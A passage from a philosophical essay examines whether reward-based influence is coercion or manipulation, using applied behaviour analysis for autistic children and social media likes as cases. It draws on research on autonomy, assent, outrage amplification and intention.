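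A reward scheme is better called coercion when refusing would leave the target without something she is entitled to and can't reasonably be expected to go without. If the hospital took away Edith's choice of bedspread and made her earn it back, it would be threatening her, but she could easily sleep under a plain one, so this is closer to the petty pressure, such as nagging, that some philosophers count as manipulation.

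The same scheme can be both coercive and manipulative if the trainer hides what the baseline was. Suppose the nurses stop Edith's free walks to get the pans scrubbed, but tell her that the hospital can no longer afford escorts. A month later they announce that they have found a way to let hard-working patients go out again, and she thanks them. This is coercive because they are making her work for something they took from her, and manipulative because they have deceived her into seeing it as a gift.

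## Rewards in the treatment of autistic children

Edith scrubbed pans to earn her walk and presumably still disliked doing it. Rewards can change a small child more deeply, because she has few settled wishes and may grow up with those her trainers encouraged. This worry is part of a long dispute over applied behaviour analysis (ABA), which uses reinforcement and related methods to change behaviour that people consider important. Its practitioners work mostly with autistic people, who communicate and experience sights, sounds and touch differently from most others. Autistic people often repeat movements such as rocking or flapping their hands, which many of them call stimming.

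### One session

Imagine a four-year-old called Nora, who is autistic and doesn't speak. She looks away from faces, and she flaps her hands when she is excited. Her therapist, Beth, wants her to make eye contact when somebody says her name.

Beth puts out several toys and snacks to see which Nora takes first. Today Nora takes a spinning top that lights up, so Beth keeps hold of it. They sit facing each other and Beth says, "Nora, look at me." Nora turns her head away. Beth waits three seconds, lifts the top until it is beside her own eyes, and repeats the instruction. Nora looks at the top, which brings her gaze close to Beth's face. Beth praises her and lets her play with the top for 15 seconds. Then she takes it back, notes that Nora needed help, and starts again.

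Over the next few attempts Beth lifts the top a little less each time, until Nora has to look without that prompt. Beth also uses shaping, giving Nora the top at first for any glance at her face, then only for a glance at her eyes, then only for one that lasts two seconds. If Nora slides off her chair, a traditional therapist leads her back and repeats the instruction, so that running away never gets her out of the task. Once Nora succeeds eight times out of ten two days in a row, Beth replaces the top with praise and asks the parents to practise at home.

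To reduce the flapping, Beth sets a timer for ten seconds. If Nora keeps her hands still until it rings, she gets a piece of biscuit. If she flaps, Beth restarts the timer without comment. Later Beth lengthens the wait to twenty seconds, then to a minute.

Nora gets nothing unpleasant for a wrong answer, but the session involves more than rewards. Leading her back to the chair teaches her that leaving doesn't work. Therapists still often physically guide children when they teach. In *Improving Use of Social Communicative Gestures by Children with Autism*, a 2026 study, 10 of the 12 children began with full physical prompts, meaning the teacher moved the child's hands through the gesture.

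### The early use of punishment

The psychologist Ole Ivar Lovaas developed the best-known programme of this kind at the University of California, Los Angeles. It typically took 40 hours a week for two years, or about 4,000 hours. Lovaas's early treatment also included slaps and electric shocks, which Lutz (2025) acknowledges in *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs* while defending today's applied behaviour analysis (ABA). Lovaas later disavowed physical punishment. Travers and Tincani (2025) argue in *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice* that blaming current therapists for this punishment is like calling oncologists barbaric because doctors once bled their patients.

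The profession's rules have changed. Under the Behavior Analyst Certification Board's *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* (2020), in force since 2022, practitioners must give priority to positive reinforcement. They may use punishment only after less intrusive methods have failed, or when the treatment team decides that going without it would be riskier. Electric shock took longer to lose official support. According to *Applied Behavior Analysis at a Crossroads* (Graber and Graber, 2025), the Association for Behavior Analysis International first proposed to accept it in narrow circumstances. Some members and chapters resigned in protest, and the association condemned the use of shock in 2022 after a vote of its members.

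The comparison with bloodletting is fair for methods, but many autistic people object to what ABA was trying to achieve, whereas doctors who gave up bloodletting were still trying to cure the same diseases. Lovaas wanted children to become indistinguishable from their peers, and a therapist can pursue that aim with rewards as well as with punishments.

### What the studies found

In 1987 Lovaas reported that nine of the 19 children in his intensive programme had reached a normal IQ and completed first grade in an ordinary class. Only one of the 40 children in his two comparison groups did. But he had not assigned the children at random, and the intensive treatment included physical punishment. He doubted that anyone could get the same results without the punishment.

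Later studies of treatment without slaps have also found gains, though smaller ones. In 2020 researchers at the University of York pooled data on individual children from early intensive programmes. After two years, these children scored about 14 points higher on IQ tests than children who had other treatment, and about 7 points higher on a scale of everyday skills. Few of the studies had assigned children to treatments at random. The same year, Micheal Sandbank and colleagues combined 150 reports on various treatments for young autistic children. Behavioural treatments had a positive effect overall, but not when the researchers counted only randomised trials. When they also left out outcomes that the assessors' expectations could have influenced, no kind of treatment had a reliable effect.

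These studies measured harm much less carefully than benefit. Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues found in 2021 that only 11 of the 150 reports mentioned adverse events. Measures of benefit such as IQ scores also can't show whether a child is glad to have stopped flapping her hands. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) argues that even the better evidence seldom concerns outcomes that matter to autistic people.

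### A dilemma about autonomy

In *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"*, Wilkenfeld and McCarthy (2020) argue that if ABA succeeds in changing a child's behaviour, it violates her autonomy whether or not it changes what she values.

If Nora's values change, she no longer enjoys flapping and no longer minds eye contact. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy compare this with an imaginary pill that would make a gay teenager heterosexual with no side effects. They think giving him the pill would be wrong because it would replace attachments that shape how he sees the world. Nora is too young to have a settled identity, but they argue that interfering early can matter more. Many professional dancers started at two, and a parent who had steered them towards something else would have taken away what became the centre of their lives.

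If her values don't change, she still wants to flap but has learned not to. This is like training gay teenagers to marry people of the opposite sex. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy consider this the more serious half of the dilemma, because hardly any ethicist would defend such training and because they suspect that ABA usually works this way. Nearly all the evidence for ABA's success concerns behaviour.

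They also reply to the objection that parents, not four-year-olds, decide about treatment. Who has the authority to decide is a separate question from whose interests the decision must respect. Even a toddler has an interest in acting on her own wishes and in developing some of them into lasting passions.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that Nora learns something that helps her get what she already wants. Suppose she loves juice and screams when she can't have it. Beth teaches her to point at the jug and gives her juice when she does. Nora's values haven't changed, and pointing doesn't conflict with them. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy accept that language and communication are reasonable goals but object to using ABA to pursue them, partly because training can hide whatever made communication hard. That is a reason to find out what is troubling Nora before teaching her to point, but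 it doesn't show that rewarding her with juice violates her autonomy.

They would allow ABA for a child with pica, who keeps trying to eat things that aren't food, if the danger is serious and no gentler method works. This exception supports a distinction between goals, because nobody could make the world safe for a child who swallows whatever she finds, but other people could easily get used to a girl who flaps her hands.

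### What autistic adults report

Some people whom therapists trained this way as children have since written about it. Max Sparrow, an autistic writer whom Wilkenfeld and McCarthy quote, says that autistic people who are trained to keep their hands still and make eye contact become able to "fake being not-autistic". Autistic people call this masking, and a therapist who rewards a child for looking less autistic is rewarding it. Hiding a reaction to a painful noise doesn't make the noise less painful. A 2018 study linked masking with suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but it didn't test whether ABA causes masking, and people who are already unhappy may mask more.

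Critics also worry that teaching children to comply makes them easier to abuse. In the eye-contact session, Nora learns that an adult will repeat an instruction until she obeys and that trying to get away is useless, and an abuser could take advantage of both lessons.

In 2023 Laura Anderson published interviews with seven autistic adults who had received applied behaviour analysis (ABA) as children. They recalled traumatic events and described lasting harm, but some also believed that they had gained important skills. In *Centering Autistic Perspectives*, Chazin, Ledford and colleagues (2024) asked autistic adults to rate goals and methods commonly used with young autistic children. Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues (2026) report in *Listening with Humility* that the great majority of the 226 respondents thought therapists should never teach eye contact or reduce repetitive movements, or should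 give these goals very low priority. Respondents strongly approved of teaching children to communicate, including how to say "stop" or "no". They disliked the use of snacks and tokens as rewards.

Their dislike of snacks makes sense given how the reward relates to the behaviour. Wanting juice is a good reason to point at it, so a child who learns to point has learned something true about how to get a drink. But wanting a biscuit is a reason to keep your hands still only when someone is handing out biscuits for it.

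### The survey on trauma

In 2018 Henny Kupferstein published an online survey of 460 people, including autistic adults and caregivers answering for autistic children. Of the autistic people who had been through applied behaviour analysis (ABA), 46 per cent had enough reported symptoms to meet her threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder. They were 86 per cent more likely to meet it than those who had not been through ABA.

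Justin Leaf and colleagues criticised her study in detail the same year. Kupferstein hadn't verified anyone's diagnosis or treatment, her questions could lead people towards the answers she expected, and caregivers had to guess at symptoms that a child might not be able to describe. People with bad memories of ABA were also more likely to take part. Travers and Tincani also reject her conclusion. They add that post-traumatic stress disorder requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, which they consider far more severe than briefly losing a toy or hearing an instruction.

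The criticism of her method is right, so 46 per cent can't be taken as the rate of trauma among people who have had ABA. Even Wilkenfeld and McCarthy, who cite the survey as a warning sign, concede that the symptoms were self-reported and the sample wasn't random. The point about definitions matters less, because a child can dread her sessions for years without meeting the criteria for any disorder, and her parents would still want to know.

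### How behaviour analysts have replied

Graber and Graber divide their colleagues' responses to such complaints into ignoring them, refuting them and reforming the practice. They favour reform and argue for it from the field's own principles. Behaviour analysts are supposed to doubt even their most cherished beliefs when the evidence contradicts them, and to care whether the people they treat value the goals and methods of treatment. Graber and Graber warn against selective doubt. Researchers who accept only randomised trials may dismiss the small studies on which behaviour analysis relies, just as behaviour analysts who accept only systematic data may dismiss what former clients say.

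Mathur and colleagues say their earlier work proposed an additive approach, in which therapists teach skills that let a child do more instead of trying to eliminate behaviour that looks autistic. Nora would learn to point but could go on flapping. This avoids Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's dilemma for many goals, but not all. Beth would also be adding a skill if she taught Nora to make eye contact, which Nora might find as unpleasant as giving up flapping. A therapist can also describe almost any suppression as adding a skill, such as "quiet hands".

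Other behaviour analysts reject much of the criticism. *Neurodiversity*, a 2025 defence, calls it perplexing that some activists regard any attempt to teach a child new behaviour as a failure to accept her. Lutz objects that critics assume every autistic person has typical intelligence, however severely impaired they appear. Someone with profound autism may need years of teaching to stop injuring himself, and he can't join an argument about whether ABA should exist. The adults who answer surveys may be poor guides to what he needs. Mathur and colleagues admit that their dialogue between behaviour analysts and scholars critical of ABA included no one who speaks little or not at all.

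The critics also disagree among themselves. *Can ABA Therapy Affirm Neurodiversity?* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2024) argues that it cannot, because a therapy that accepted autism as a natural difference would no longer be ABA. The two critical scholars in the dialogue called this "wrong-headed", since the principles of reinforcement apply to everyone. They want therapists to learn, for example, that a meltdown caused by noise is not a tantrum. Much of this disagreement is about what to call a reformed practice, and all of these critics would want Beth to stop rewarding Nora for keeping her hands still.

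### Whose wants count

When Scott's wife rewarded him for using the hamper, it made sense to ask what he had wanted before the first kiss, because he was an adult with views about his own bedroom. Nora, at four, has strong likes and dislikes but hardly any views about how she wants to live, and the training may help to form her later views. If it works so well that at twenty she prefers to keep her hands still and feels embarrassed when she sees someone flap, it isn't obvious whether Beth got her to do something she didn't want.

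The wants Nora had before the training can't settle on their own whether Beth wronged her. Nora wanted to flap, but at four she also wanted to run into the road and never brush her teeth, and she couldn't want to read because she didn't know what reading was. If a child's existing wants always decided, nobody could bring up a child. Her wants are still evidence of how hard the training is on her now. A girl who cries whenever she has to look at a face is suffering, whatever she thinks of eye contact at twenty.

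Another answer is to judge the training by what Nora wants afterwards, so that Beth did her no wrong if Nora is content at twenty. The problem is that this standard favours training that changes a person more thoroughly. If Beth had rewarded flapping and made Nora ashamed of still hands, Nora might have been equally content with that.

Nora's approval of her training would be only weak evidence that it was good for her. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 95 per cent of people approve of their training if it was good for them, and that 80 per cent approve even if it was bad for them, because it also shaped their standards. If Nora approves, the odds that it was good for her rise by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2. If she disapproves, the odds that it was bad for her rise by a factor of 20/5, or 4. A complaint from someone whose training encouraged her to approve is therefore much stronger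 evidence than her approval would have been, which is a reason to take the objections of autistic adults seriously. But the calculation assumes that people are asked at random, and those who write about their therapy have chosen to do so.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster studied a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning a want that someone unknowingly adjusts to what is available. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience. To tell adaptation from learning, he suggested checking whether the preference reverses. Someone who prefers the village while living there, the city after moving, and the village again on her return is adapting to wherever she is. If she still prefers the city after going back, she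 has probably learned from trying both.

The same check would be useful for Nora. If she flaps happily all summer at a camp for autistic teenagers and stops liking it again when school starts, her preference for still hands probably depends on who is watching. If she has been free to do either for years and continues to prefer still hands, that preference counts for more. But a habit or a sense of shame might also survive the summer. Elster's account also covers only part of the complaint, because the fox talked himself out of wanting the grapes, whereas Beth deliberately set out to change Nora.

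The American philosopher John Christman judges whether a desire is a person's own by its history instead of its content. In his 1991 paper "Autonomy and Personal History", the desire is her own if she paid attention to how it was developing and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also be able to reflect on the process without self-deception, and nothing in the process may have hindered her reflection. He later put more weight on whether she would feel alienated from the desire after thinking about its history.

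This suggests a third answer, that it depends on what Nora would endorse if she knew how she came to want it. If she watched recordings of her sessions at twenty, she would see herself learn to point at the juice and laugh when it arrived. She would also see Beth lead her back to the chair for the ninth time because she wouldn't look at Beth. She might be glad she was taught to point but angry about the eye contact, even though she now makes eye contact easily and had never thought to object.

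Christman's conditions give the right answer about Wilkenfeld and McCarthy's pill. A teenager who knew what it would do and objected would resist the change, so being happy afterwards wouldn't make his new desires his own. Nora's case is harder, because at four she couldn't attend to the process in the way Christman requires. We have to ask her as an adult, after the training has helped to shape her. If it taught her above all to please the people in charge, she may approve of the recordings because she approves of whatever therapists do. Christman can rightly reply that such training hinders reflection and so disqualifies her approval, but it may be very hard to tell from outside whether she is reflecting or just being agreeable.

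Beth also needs an answer sixteen years before Nora can watch the recordings. She can only predict what Nora would endorse, and some predictions are much safer than others. Almost anyone would be glad to have been stopped from swallowing batteries or taught to ask for a drink. The survey of autistic adults suggests that Nora would probably not be glad of the lessons in keeping still. As Lutz would point out, that prediction is less certain if Nora turns out to have a profound intellectual disability. She may then never be able to endorse or reject anything in Christman's sense, and Beth would have to rely more on Nora's comfort, her safety and how much she can do for herself.

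The third answer is the best of the three for choosing goals, as long as Beth also counts the distress the training causes now. Unlike the first answer, it allows a therapist to change a child, and unlike the second, it doesn't let a successful change justify itself.

### How a child who does not speak can refuse

Nora can't give legally valid consent, but she can show whether she is willing to take part. In September 2021, the Behavior Analyst Certification Board added to its code a definition of assent as vocal or nonvocal behaviour that people can take to indicate this willingness. The code requires practitioners to obtain assent "when applicable", but it doesn't specify that Beth must stop if Nora turns away. Under the code, a service organisation or research committee may require assent and will then set out how to assess it.

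Research ethics has stricter rules on assent. *Why children's research assent matters* explains that researchers must always respect a child's dissent and must not treat its absence as assent. A girl who sits limply at the table, for example, has not given assent. The article also reports that practice often falls short, and that many children with cancer enter studies without giving explicit assent.

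Recent work describes how a child who doesn't speak can show assent or refusal. *Before the Potty Party*, on preparing practitioners for toilet training, lists signs of assent such as walking into the bathroom or sticking a happy face rather than a sad one on a picture of it. A therapist can also let the child try a small part of the procedure first. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2025) adds that children express preferences through enthusiasm, distress, disengagement and refusal. None of these signs has a fixed meaning. A child who turns away may want to stop, or may listen better without looking. Beth has to learn how Nora refuses things she is known to dislike, then watch for the same signs in the session.

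If Nora refuses, *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* recommends finding out what would make her willing, for example by changing the materials or the order or timing of the tasks. Beth might put the top away, wait, and try again on the floor. If Nora refuses every time Beth asks for eye contact, Beth should drop the goal. The article allows exceptions when honouring a refusal would endanger the child or harm her long-term quality of life. Safety is a fairly clear limit, but long-term quality of life is much vaguer, since the therapists who taught children to hide their flapping also thought they were improving it.

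Some researchers now check for assent at every session. In *Play-Based Naturalistic Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Intervention*, a study of how to help autistic pupils communicate during play, staff began each session by asking a question such as "Want to come and play?" They would have stopped if a child had shown signs of dissent, but none did. This is encouraging, but most children like to play, so we can't infer much from the study about how often therapists would have to stop if they were teaching something unpleasant.

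### Whether assent or parental consent removes the charge

Rewards complicate assent, because a therapist can reinforce assent too. If Nora gets the top for walking to the table, she may walk there happily even if she hates what follows. Her walking shows that she wants the top. It is better evidence of assent if she can have the top whether or not she works, since she then loses nothing by refusing. Some therapists arrange this.

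In a 2022 study, Adithyan Rajaraman and colleagues let children whose behaviour was dangerous choose at any moment whether to practise new skills for rewards, enjoy the same rewards without practising, or leave the room. The children mostly chose to practise.

Under that arrangement, it would be hard to accuse Beth of pressure, because Nora could have the top, skip the lesson and lose nothing. But Nora can assent only to what she understands, and at four that is roughly whether she wants to be in this room with this person and this toy. She can't agree to become someone who is embarrassed by flapping. If Beth cheerfully teaches her that flapping is shameful, Nora may come to believe something false about herself, even if she enjoys the lesson. That would still fit Robert Noggle's definition, on which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake.

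Some definitions treat influence as manipulation when it bypasses reason. Under these definitions, a treatment that rewards a child can be manipulative even if the child assents to it. But they also count teaching a small child to say "thank you" as manipulation, so they don't separate good teaching from bad.

Parental consent gives Beth permission to treat Nora. It also partly answers Marcia Baron's objection that manipulators make decisions that belong to others, since this decision doesn't yet belong to Nora. But it can't change how the rewards affect her. Daniel's complaint about Ruth would have been the same even if his mother had given Ruth permission to train him to cook.

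The parents' consent may also be weaker than it looks. The Behavior Analyst Certification Board says that informed consent includes understanding the risks and being free to decline without adverse consequences. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy report that American parents often hear that ABA is the only effective treatment, and that in many states it has been the only one public insurance covers. A mother who signs because she believes her daughter will never speak without ABA hasn't had much choice.

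Nora should have more say in the decision as she gets older. By nine she may be able to speak through a tablet, and Beth can explain why she wants Nora to practise something and listen to her answer. If Nora says that she likes flapping and means to go on, and Beth keeps slipping her rewards for still hands, the form her parents signed does not excuse it. Nora is then in the same position as Martin, whose colleagues had heard his refusal and brought out the chocolates anyway.

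## Likes on social media

Beth chose every reward Nora got and noted what each one was for, but the likes on a social media post come from dozens of people, most of whom have no plan for its author. Suppose Colin, a retired bus driver, starts posting about his town. His photographs of the canal get about five likes each. One evening he loses his temper over the closing of the library, and fifty people like what he writes. By autumn most of his posts are furious ones about the council, cyclists or the new bins. He tells his sister that he reads them back in the morning and doesn't want to be the man who wrote them, but the next night he writes another.

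If the likes did this to Colin, it is hard to say who, if anyone, manipulated him. His followers pressed the like button. Designers decided to include the button and to show everyone the count. The company running the site may also have learned how the count affects people like Colin and left it unchanged.

### Whether likes make people post more often

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people post on the same principle as a rat presses a lever. A rat presses faster when food comes more often, because every minute it waits costs it more food. But posting takes effort, so nobody should post constantly. In their model, a post that follows a wait of τ has a net value of

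R − C/τ − R̄τ

where R is the reward it earns in likes, C is how much the person minds the effort of posting in quick succession, and R̄ is the average reward they have come to expect. The C/τ term makes hurrying expensive and the R̄τ term makes waiting expensive. For a given R̄, the best wait is √(C/R̄). If C is 4 and R̄ is 1, in invented units, that is two days. If the average reward becomes four times as large, it falls to one day.

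The researchers tested this model on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half were Instagram users who had entered a photography contest, and the rest shared pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening. For about 70 per cent of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than assuming that each person posts at a steady rate. The gaps between Instagram posts were about 18 per cent, or some eight hours, shorter when the reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the gaps were between 8 and 18 per cent shorter.

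Figures like these can mislead, because a gardener has more to photograph in June and may also get more likes then. So the researchers ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each post earned up to 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11 per cent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

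This is good evidence that likes affect how soon people post again, but the effect is far from a compulsion. When the researchers sorted users into four groups by how they learned, one group hardly responded to likes. The study also doesn't address Colin's main complaint, because the researchers measured when people posted, not what they wrote.

### Whether likes teach outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage. They defined this as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then applied the program to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger whom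 United had dragged off an overbooked plane.

The researchers tested whether the likes and shares that someone's outrage earned on one day predicted how much outrage they expressed the next. They controlled for how often the person tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed that week and how much feedback their other tweets got. When feedback on someone's outrage doubled, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day.

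The study doesn't support projecting a 2.5 per cent increase every day, which would double Colin's outrage in four weeks. His likes would have to keep doubling, and recent feedback affected people less the longer they had been tweeting. That could mean that likes had most of their effect early on, as Brady and colleagues suggest. It could also mean that people settle into a style and stop paying attention to feedback.

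Another result fits Colin's experience better. When outrage earned more approval than usual, people expressed more of it the next day. When it earned less than usual, one of the two groups cut back and the other didn't. The researchers think this may be because people notice fifty likes more easily than they notice missing ones. If so, Colin could pick up a habit of outrage from a few successes and keep it through a string of failures.

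People also learn outrage without any reward. Users whose networks were more politically extreme expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and likes affected them less. In two experiments with 120 people each, participants scrolled through a dozen tweets and then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. Those who had seen a mostly outraged feed usually began with outrage, before anyone had rewarded them. In the first experiment, outrage always earned more likes, and participants came to choose it more often even if the feed they had seen contained no outrage.

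These experiments show that likes can cause people to post outrage, which the Twitter records alone can't establish. But the researchers had told participants to collect as many likes as possible, so posting outrage was a good way to do the task. Unlike Colin, the participants had not said that they didn't want to behave this way, and neither had the people whose opinions Verplanck's students rewarded. Nobody has yet measured how strongly likes affect someone who objects to the behaviour they encourage.

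Posting outrage also differs from feeling it. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they were about something they had just posted, and readers of the posts consistently overestimated their outrage. Colin may therefore be calmer than his followers think. He may also get less encouragement than a politician would, since Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023) found what their title states: *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures than for ordinary users*.

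### Use that people do not want

"Digital Addiction" (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment that measured how much people use social media against their own better judgement. Some of the roughly 2,000 American smartphone users in the experiment received an app for setting daily limits on their own screen time. They were neither required nor paid to set limits, but they cut their use of social media, browsers and YouTube by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, which suggests that they had been scrolling more than they wanted to.

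The researchers paid other participants to use these apps less for three weeks. Those participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day and were still using the apps somewhat less weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The researchers estimated from these results that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. That figure depends on their model of how people make choices, so it is less certain than the 22 minutes. It also means that most use is probably not excessive by people's own standards.

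A person who sets a limit wants to scroll but would rather not want to, which is perhaps the reverse of the reluctant Daniel's position. Colin has the same attitude to his anger, but the economists measured time, not tone. A 2025 study by Smitha Milli and colleagues is closer to his problem. It compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking program chose for people with the ones they would have seen in chronological order. The program, which favoured tweets likely to attract likes, replies and shares, showed people more anger and hostility towards political opponents. Readers said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political tweets the program had picked.

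So the readers who reward Colin may not want his anger either. They respond to it when they see it, the program then shows it to more people, and he takes the result as a sign of what they like.

### What the number of likes tells Colin

Suppose the site shows Colin's photograph of the canal to 100 people and his attack on the council to 1,000 (these figures are invented). If one in twenty people likes each post, the photograph gets 5 likes and the attack gets 50. Colin concludes that people like his anger ten times as much, but the attack got more likes only because the site showed it to ten times as many people.

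Daniel can see who is smiling at him across the dinner table, but Colin's likes depend on the company as well as his followers. His followers decide whether to press the button, and the company decides how many of them see the post. Brady and colleagues point out that corporate interests therefore shape what users learn, even if designers don't intend to amplify outrage. Designers who aim only to keep people active on the site will amplify outrage if it keeps people active.

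The people who might have trained Colin differ in what they want from him and what they know.

| Who | Wants to change what Colin does | Knows that the likes make him angrier |
|---|---|---|
| Followers who simply approve | No | Probably not |
| Designers who choose the reward system | Yes, they want him to post more | Not necessarily |
| A company that has studied the effect and keeps it | Yes, it wants him to post more | Yes |

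Strictly, the followers aren't trainers at all. They like the post and press the button, as someone might laugh at a joke.

Facebook introduced its like button in 2009. Justin Rosenstein, who helped build it, has said that he wanted to make it easy to spread a little positivity. In 2017, Sean Parker, the company's first president, said that he and other founders of social networks knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology to keep people coming back, and "did it anyway". Parker had left Facebook before the button existed, and people may exaggerate their own cunning in hindsight. Still, the two accounts show that designers can think very differently about the same kind of reward.

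Better evidence about what Facebook later knew comes from thousands of pages of internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed in 2021, and that the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* reported on. From 2017 the company's ranking program counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Staff warned that this could favour posts that made people angry. In 2019 company researchers reported that a change in the ranking had caused a Polish political party's share of negative posts to rise from about half to 80 per cent. Parties that had made this shift worried about its effect on democracy. Facebook said that the change was meant to bring friends and families closer together. It cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020, and according to the documents, people used the site as much as before.

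The Polish party knew what it was doing and why, so the ranking acted as an incentive. The party could have refused, though it would have reached fewer voters. Colin has noticed that angry posts get more likes, but he doesn't know how much of the difference comes from the ranking.

### Whether manipulation has to be intended

The people who argued about Sutherland's kisses in 2012 also disagreed about this. One participant thought that a wife manipulates her husband if she says "thank you" to reinforce his behaviour, but not if she says it because she is grateful, even if the effect is the same. They compared manipulating to lying, congratulating and taking a vow, which nobody can do without knowing it.

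An opponent found it troubling to approve of manipulation only as long as the manipulator is unaware of it. If hurting people is wrong, it was wrong before you noticed you were doing it, and you should have learned to notice.

Each side chose a comparison that favours its own view. People can hurt someone by accident because "hurt" describes an effect, but they can't lie by accident because "lie" describes an attempt. The opponent's argument is also about whether an influence is wrong, which doesn't settle whether it is manipulation.

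The opponent then raised the case of someone so practised at reinforcement that they do it without thinking, and argued that this was surely still manipulation. The reply was that a baseball player who has trained for years hits a fast ball without thinking, but still hits it on purpose. This is right, so a company can't escape the charge of manipulation just because a program now hands out the rewards without anyone there thinking about Colin.

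One participant described a husband who felt trained, although nobody had planned anything. He complained that he got back rubs only while washing the dishes. His partner was bewildered, but began to pay attention and found that he was right. The partner's best guess was that his hunched posture at the sink seemed to invite a back rub, and that the partner rarely walked past him in that position at other times. The partner solved the problem by giving him back rubs at other times too.

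The husband was right that his back rubs depended on his doing the dishes, and they might have led him to do the dishes more often. He was wrong only in thinking that his partner was manipulating him. Still, it would have been a poor answer for his partner to say so and change nothing. If his partner had kept rubbing his back only at the sink because clean plates were convenient, his second complaint would have been much better justified.

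*Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses an example by Marcia Baron that supports the view that manipulation requires intention. Someone apologises for manipulating a friend and adds, "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". The apology sounds odd because the second part seems to take back the first. But it wouldn't sound odd to say, "I'm sorry I only rubbed your back when you were at the sink. I didn't realise." This suggests that "manipulate" implies a purpose that "reward" doesn't.

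But a person can have a purpose without recognising it. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Her purpose is to make them feel guilty, and the presents do, although she sincerely thinks she is just being generous. If Joan later recognised her purpose, she could apologise for having manipulated them without realising it, and they would know what she meant.

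In her 2014 paper, Baron argues that someone can manipulate without intending to, as long as they intend to get the other person to do something and are reckless about how they do it. This fits Joan and also Baron's view of manipulativeness as a kind of arrogance, since arrogant people seldom think of themselves as arrogant. It doesn't fit Colin's followers, who aren't trying to get him to do anything.

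### Indifference to reasons

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) treats indifference as central to manipulation. In his view, a manipulator is negligent about revealing reasons, choosing a way to influence someone because it works rather than because it helps them see what reasons they have. Klenk compares this to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who wants you to believe something false. Likewise, a designer may not want to mislead Colin, yet not care whether fifty likes give him a good reason to write another angry post, as long as he writes one.

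Klenk also distinguishes being manipulated from someone else's manipulative behaviour. He thinks a person's behaviour counts as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife because Iago has deceived him into thinking her unfaithful. If Iago had been an android, Othello would have the same complaint about how he came to believe this. If Othello had got the idea from a bad dream, his mistake would be just as terrible, but manipulation wouldn't have caused it. Klenk concludes that technology without intentions can still leave people manipulated.

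On this view Colin has to find an injustice, but he doesn't have to find a guilty person. The misleading count could be an injustice if the company owes its users an honest picture of how others respond to them. People who think the company owes users only a working website will disagree. The account has the same weakness as Wertheimer's account of coercion, because nobody can apply it without first deciding what Colin is entitled to.

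Critics of views like Klenk's can also object that if manipulation doesn't require intention, too much counts as manipulation. Suppose a comedian's jokes get cruder because audiences laugh more at the crude ones, and he comes to dislike his own act. The audiences didn't consider his reasons, but it would be absurd to say that they manipulated him. Otherwise, any ordinary social reinforcement would be manipulation if its target regretted the result.

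Klenk's account of manipulative behaviour can avoid this, because it applies only to people who *choose* a means of influence, and the audience doesn't choose one. But the account still seems to cover a man who wears cologne on a date because it works, and a teacher who claps her hands to get her class's attention. Klenk could answer that the teacher does care about her pupils' reasons, because she wants their attention so that she can explain something. The man with the cologne is harder to excuse. Indifference to reasons seems to matter much more when the other person has good reason to resist, as Colin has, than when the influence could do little harm, as on the date.

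### Followers, designers and the company

Colin's followers didn't manipulate him. They approved of what he wrote and said so, which is ordinary social reinforcement on a larger scale, and they had no way of knowing that he would regret it. Fifty such likes together aren't manipulation either. A campaigner who liked only his angriest posts to keep him attacking the council would be different, especially if she used several accounts. If Colin told his followers that he was trying to calm down, they could still laugh at his insults, but anyone who cheered him on to see him lose his temper would be acting against his known wishes.

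Whether the designers manipulated Colin depends on which behaviour they meant to influence. If they added the button so that people could show approval easily, they manipulated nobody, although they may have been careless about the consequences. If they chose and adjusted the rewards to keep people posting, and didn't care whether people had any reason to post, then by both Klenk's standard and Baron's they manipulated Colin into posting more. That charge seems fair for the posts he would rather not have written. It doesn't follow that they manipulated him into being angry, because photographs of the canal could have suited them just as well.

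A company that knows about the anger can't claim that the effect never occurred to it. But as with Ruth's thanks, one can know about an effect without aiming at it. A brewer knows that some customers drink more than they want to. He may owe them help, and he may be exploiting them, but if the beer is accurately labelled, he isn't manipulating them by selling it.

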